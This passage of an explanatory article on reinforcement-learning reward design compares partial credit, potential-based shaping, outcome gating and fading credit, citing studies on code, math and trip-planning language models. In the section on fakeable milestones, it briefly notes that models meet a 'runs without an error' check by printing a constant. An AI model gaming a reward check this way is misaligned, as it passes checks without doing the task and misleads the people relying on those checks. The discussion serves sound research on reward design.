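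Partial credit may speed up learning without improving final performance. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to bring a crystal to a target orientation. It learned more slowly with a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 100 at the target than with a reward for each useful movement, but it performed equally well by the end of training.

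Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, found a similar pattern in language models that write programs. They compared a reward for passing every test with a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. The fractional reward is outcome-gated credit with a cap just below R, since a program that passes 19 of 20 tests earns 0.95. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16. RLOO is a method like GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

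| Model and method | One attempt, success only | One attempt, pass rate | 16 attempts, success only | 16 attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the first row's experiment, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training, but the lead disappeared. To find out why, the researchers took 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed and used a language model to separate nearly correct programs from those with an unsuitable approach. In 225 of the 392 groups, training encouraged an unsuitable program and discouraged a nearly correct one. For example, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, so it scored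 higher than a program with a better method but a small logical error.

Partial credit matters more when success is very rare. In *SLOPE* (2026), agents did significantly better with hand-written stage rewards than with a success reward alone. The same was true in the key-and-door tasks where a language model wrote the rewards.

In group-relative training, a model learns from a success-only reward only when a group contains both a success and a failure, so a designer can estimate how many groups will be mixed in this way. With 16 attempts per group, 15% of groups are mixed at a success rate of 1%, 56% at 5% and 97% at 20%. At a 5% success rate, the success reward alone is therefore worth trying first.

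### When partial completion is worth something

Suppose an open door is worth 0.5 to the designer even if the agent never reaches the goal. The door route is then worth 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the agent is right to prefer it to the window. The designer should reward the open door at its full value. Potential-based shaping would cancel that value, outcome gating would ignore it after a success, and a cap might reduce it. The reward should still be one-time, because opening the same door again adds no value.

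Sometimes a model is trained on one task to improve its performance on others. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) trains language models to put pieces of a document in order so that they do better on other tasks with long inputs. It compares a reward that gives credit for partly correct orders with one that only rewards exact orders. On a separate benchmark, the two rewards led to similar scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the exact-order reward led to much worse scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. An exact order has no special value here, so the designer has less reason to keep partial credit small.

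Programs are usually different. A program that fails one test may be useless, so passing the other tests is only evidence of progress.

### Repeatable and fakeable milestones

One-time rewards are simplest when the task prevents repetition, as with Pacman's food pellets. In Go, as Zhai and colleagues note, it is unclear what the milestones would be. In a maze, an agent can return to any square, so a designer who wants to reward progress can record which squares have already earned a reward. A potential that depends only on the agent's position needs no such record.

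If the agent can fake a milestone, the designer should assume it will collect the milestone's full reward without making progress. Leaving the milestone out may be better than using an unreliable check. "Runs without an error" was a poor milestone for the models that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained, because a program that prints a constant meets it.

### Training on whole attempts

Correctly built potential-based shaping has no effect on training that compares only the total rewards of whole attempts. If the success reward alone is too sparse for such training, the designer has to use intermediate rewards that can change which attempts score highest.

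*Physics-R1* (2026), a project on physics problems with images, recommends rewarding only correct answers. One reason is that extra credit increases the standard deviation within a group, which reduces the advantage of a correct answer. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, and the extra credit is spread evenly between 0 and Δ regardless of correctness, that advantage is about

(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p) + Δ²/12).

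With the project's Δ of 0.45, the advantage falls from 1 to 0.97 at p = 0.5, from 3 to 2.75 at p = 0.1, and from 9.9 to 6.1 at p = 0.01. The reduction is small unless success is rare, which is when designers are most likely to want partial credit.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, also found that a plain pass-rate reward could do worse than a success-only reward. For 53% of the problems in one collection, over 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that more than 80% of the model's attempts passed each one. The pass rate therefore mostly measured performance on easy tests. Their method, VeRPO, gives a test less weight if most attempts pass it or if many other tests have a similar pass rate. It also calculates the advantages for success and partial credit separately, without dividing by the standard deviation, and then adds them.

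In the best case, models trained with VeRPO solved 8.83 percentage points more problems in one attempt than models trained with the methods it was compared against. This suggests that partial credit can help when it measures progress on the hard part of a problem. The designer has to choose how much the partial credit counts, because the sum of the test weights can equal or exceed the success reward.

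### Finding a usable potential

If the potential is the optimal value of each state, an agent needs to look only one step ahead. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that the reward for a step then measures how that step compares with the best one. In the grid, the start is worth 1 and the door route is worth 0.6, so committing to the door would immediately earn −0.4.

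A designer who knew these values would hardly need to train an agent. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, therefore asked how much a rough estimate can help. They assumed that the true value of each state is at most β times the designer's estimate. An agent can then rule out an action if the upper limit on its value is below the value of the best action. Suppose the designer estimates the door route at 0.5, and the window's value is 1. With β = 1.5, the door's value is at most 0.75, so the agent soon stops trying the door and never has to explore beyond it. With β = 2, the limit is also 1, so the agent can't rule out the door.

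Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, caps the agent's value estimates at β times the designer's and scales an exploration bonus by the designer's estimate, instead of adding that estimate as a potential. The bonus shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits, so after 100 visits it is about a tenth of its size after one. They proved that the main term in their upper bound on the reward lost during learning depends on the states that remain after pruning, not on all states.

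In simulations, the gain was large when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal on one side, because the estimates let it ignore the other side. In a single corridor, where all exploration led the same way, the gain was much smaller. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 gave similar results, while a very large β slowed learning. But the researchers made their estimates by randomly rescaling the true values, so the simulations don't show that a designer could produce estimates this good.

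General-purpose potentials are easier to obtain but less reliable. *SLOPE* tested two that encouraged exploration, one based on similarity and one on entropy. Both worked reasonably well on simple tasks but did much worse as tasks got harder.

#### The cost of estimating progress

A designer can also estimate a state's value by trying to finish the task from there several times. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested this on small language models solving mathematics problems. They divided each answer into six segments and generated four continuations from each of the five points between them. They used the fraction of correct continuations to estimate the chance of success from each point. Each segment received credit for the change in that estimate, the same difference a potential-based reward would use.

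After equal numbers of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 percentage points more accurate with this credit than with success-only training. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, success-only training made 584 updates, compared with 50 for training with this credit, and finished 14.3 percentage points ahead. With the same training time, it finished 7.8 percentage points ahead. Using one continuation per point reduced these gaps to 6.8 and 2.2 percentage points.

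The study used several random seeds and fixed its main comparisons in advance, so it is good evidence that the method takes too much computation for these models. It isn't evidence against potentials that take little computation, such as the distance to a goal. Designers should compare rewards using the same total amount of computation, including what is used to calculate the reward.

### When even the best policy often fails

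Outcome gating hardly helps if even the best policy usually fails. For example, suppose p* is 5% and the designer is willing to lose one percentage point of success probability. The earlier bounds limit an ordinary cap to 0.01R and a gated one to about 0.0104R, and credit that small may not guide the agent at all.

Easier training tasks may help more than larger credit. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models to plan trips that satisfy rules about budgets, preferences and consistency. A model with about 3 billion parameters succeeded on 25.9% of test queries after training on 1,000 hard queries, 45.3% after training on the same number of easy ones, and 49.9% after training on a mixture of difficulties. All three versions received partial credit early in training, which evidently didn't make up for a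 lack of easier queries.

Singh and colleagues found smaller gains from choosing problems that a model was likely to solve about half the time. With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Doubling the initial learning rate came within half a point of these gains.

### Combining the designs

A designer can use a potential and also keep it small relative to the success reward. Deducting the potential at the end of the episode preserves the optimal policy. If the code omits that deduction, the potential becomes ordinary partial credit, but its small size limits the damage. In the grid, with potentials of 0.12 for the key and 0.3 for the open door, the window would remain the best choice even with this error. The drawback is that smaller potentials give the agent weaker guidance.

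Another combination is capped partial credit that fades to zero during training. If the designer multiplies the milestone rewards by a coefficient c, the door route is worth 0.6 + 0.5c, and the window becomes the best choice once c falls below 0.8. By then, the agent may have learned to go straight to the door, so it will find the window only if it is still exploring enough. A slow fade keeps the bias longer, while a fast one may remove the guidance before the agent can succeed without it. The bonus in UCBVI-Shaped avoids a fixed schedule because it fades separately for each action as the agent gains experience with it.

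The evidence for phasing out partial credit during training is mixed. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), researchers rewarded a language model for each test its programs passed, then switched to a success-only reward after 100 training steps. On problems where the model rarely succeeded at first, it improved faster and more steadily than it did with a success-only reward throughout. Li and colleagues made a similar switch after 256 of 768 steps and found no clear benefit. Their final model solved 40.6% of problems in one attempt, the same as with success-only training. A likely reason is that the success reward already gave their model enough to learn from, since the model could solve about three-quarters of the training problems by the end.

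Wu and colleagues compared four kinds of reward for the trip-planning task. The dense reward gave credit for the share of rules satisfied, plus more credit for satisfying a whole category and for full success. The category reward left out the credit for the share of rules satisfied. The table shows the percentage of successful plans.

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Success only | Category | Dense | Dense, then success only |
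|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.9 | 33.8 | 30.1 | 33.1 | 34.9 |
| 3B | 12.2 | 46.6 | 48.2 | 47.0 | 49.9 |
| 7B | 19.7 | 60.9 | 58.9 | 62.8 | 57.0 |

They conclude that smaller models benefit from the staged reward and that the largest does better with the dense one throughout. But each figure comes from 1,000 test queries and has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, so most of these differences are weak evidence. The dense reward also lowered the 7B model's average accuracy on unrelated question-answering tasks from 41.9% to 36.7%, while success-only training lowered it to 38.7%.

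If a designer uses fading credit, the success rate is a better guide than a fixed number of steps for deciding when to remove it. In group-relative training, the credit has served its main purpose once most groups contain a success.
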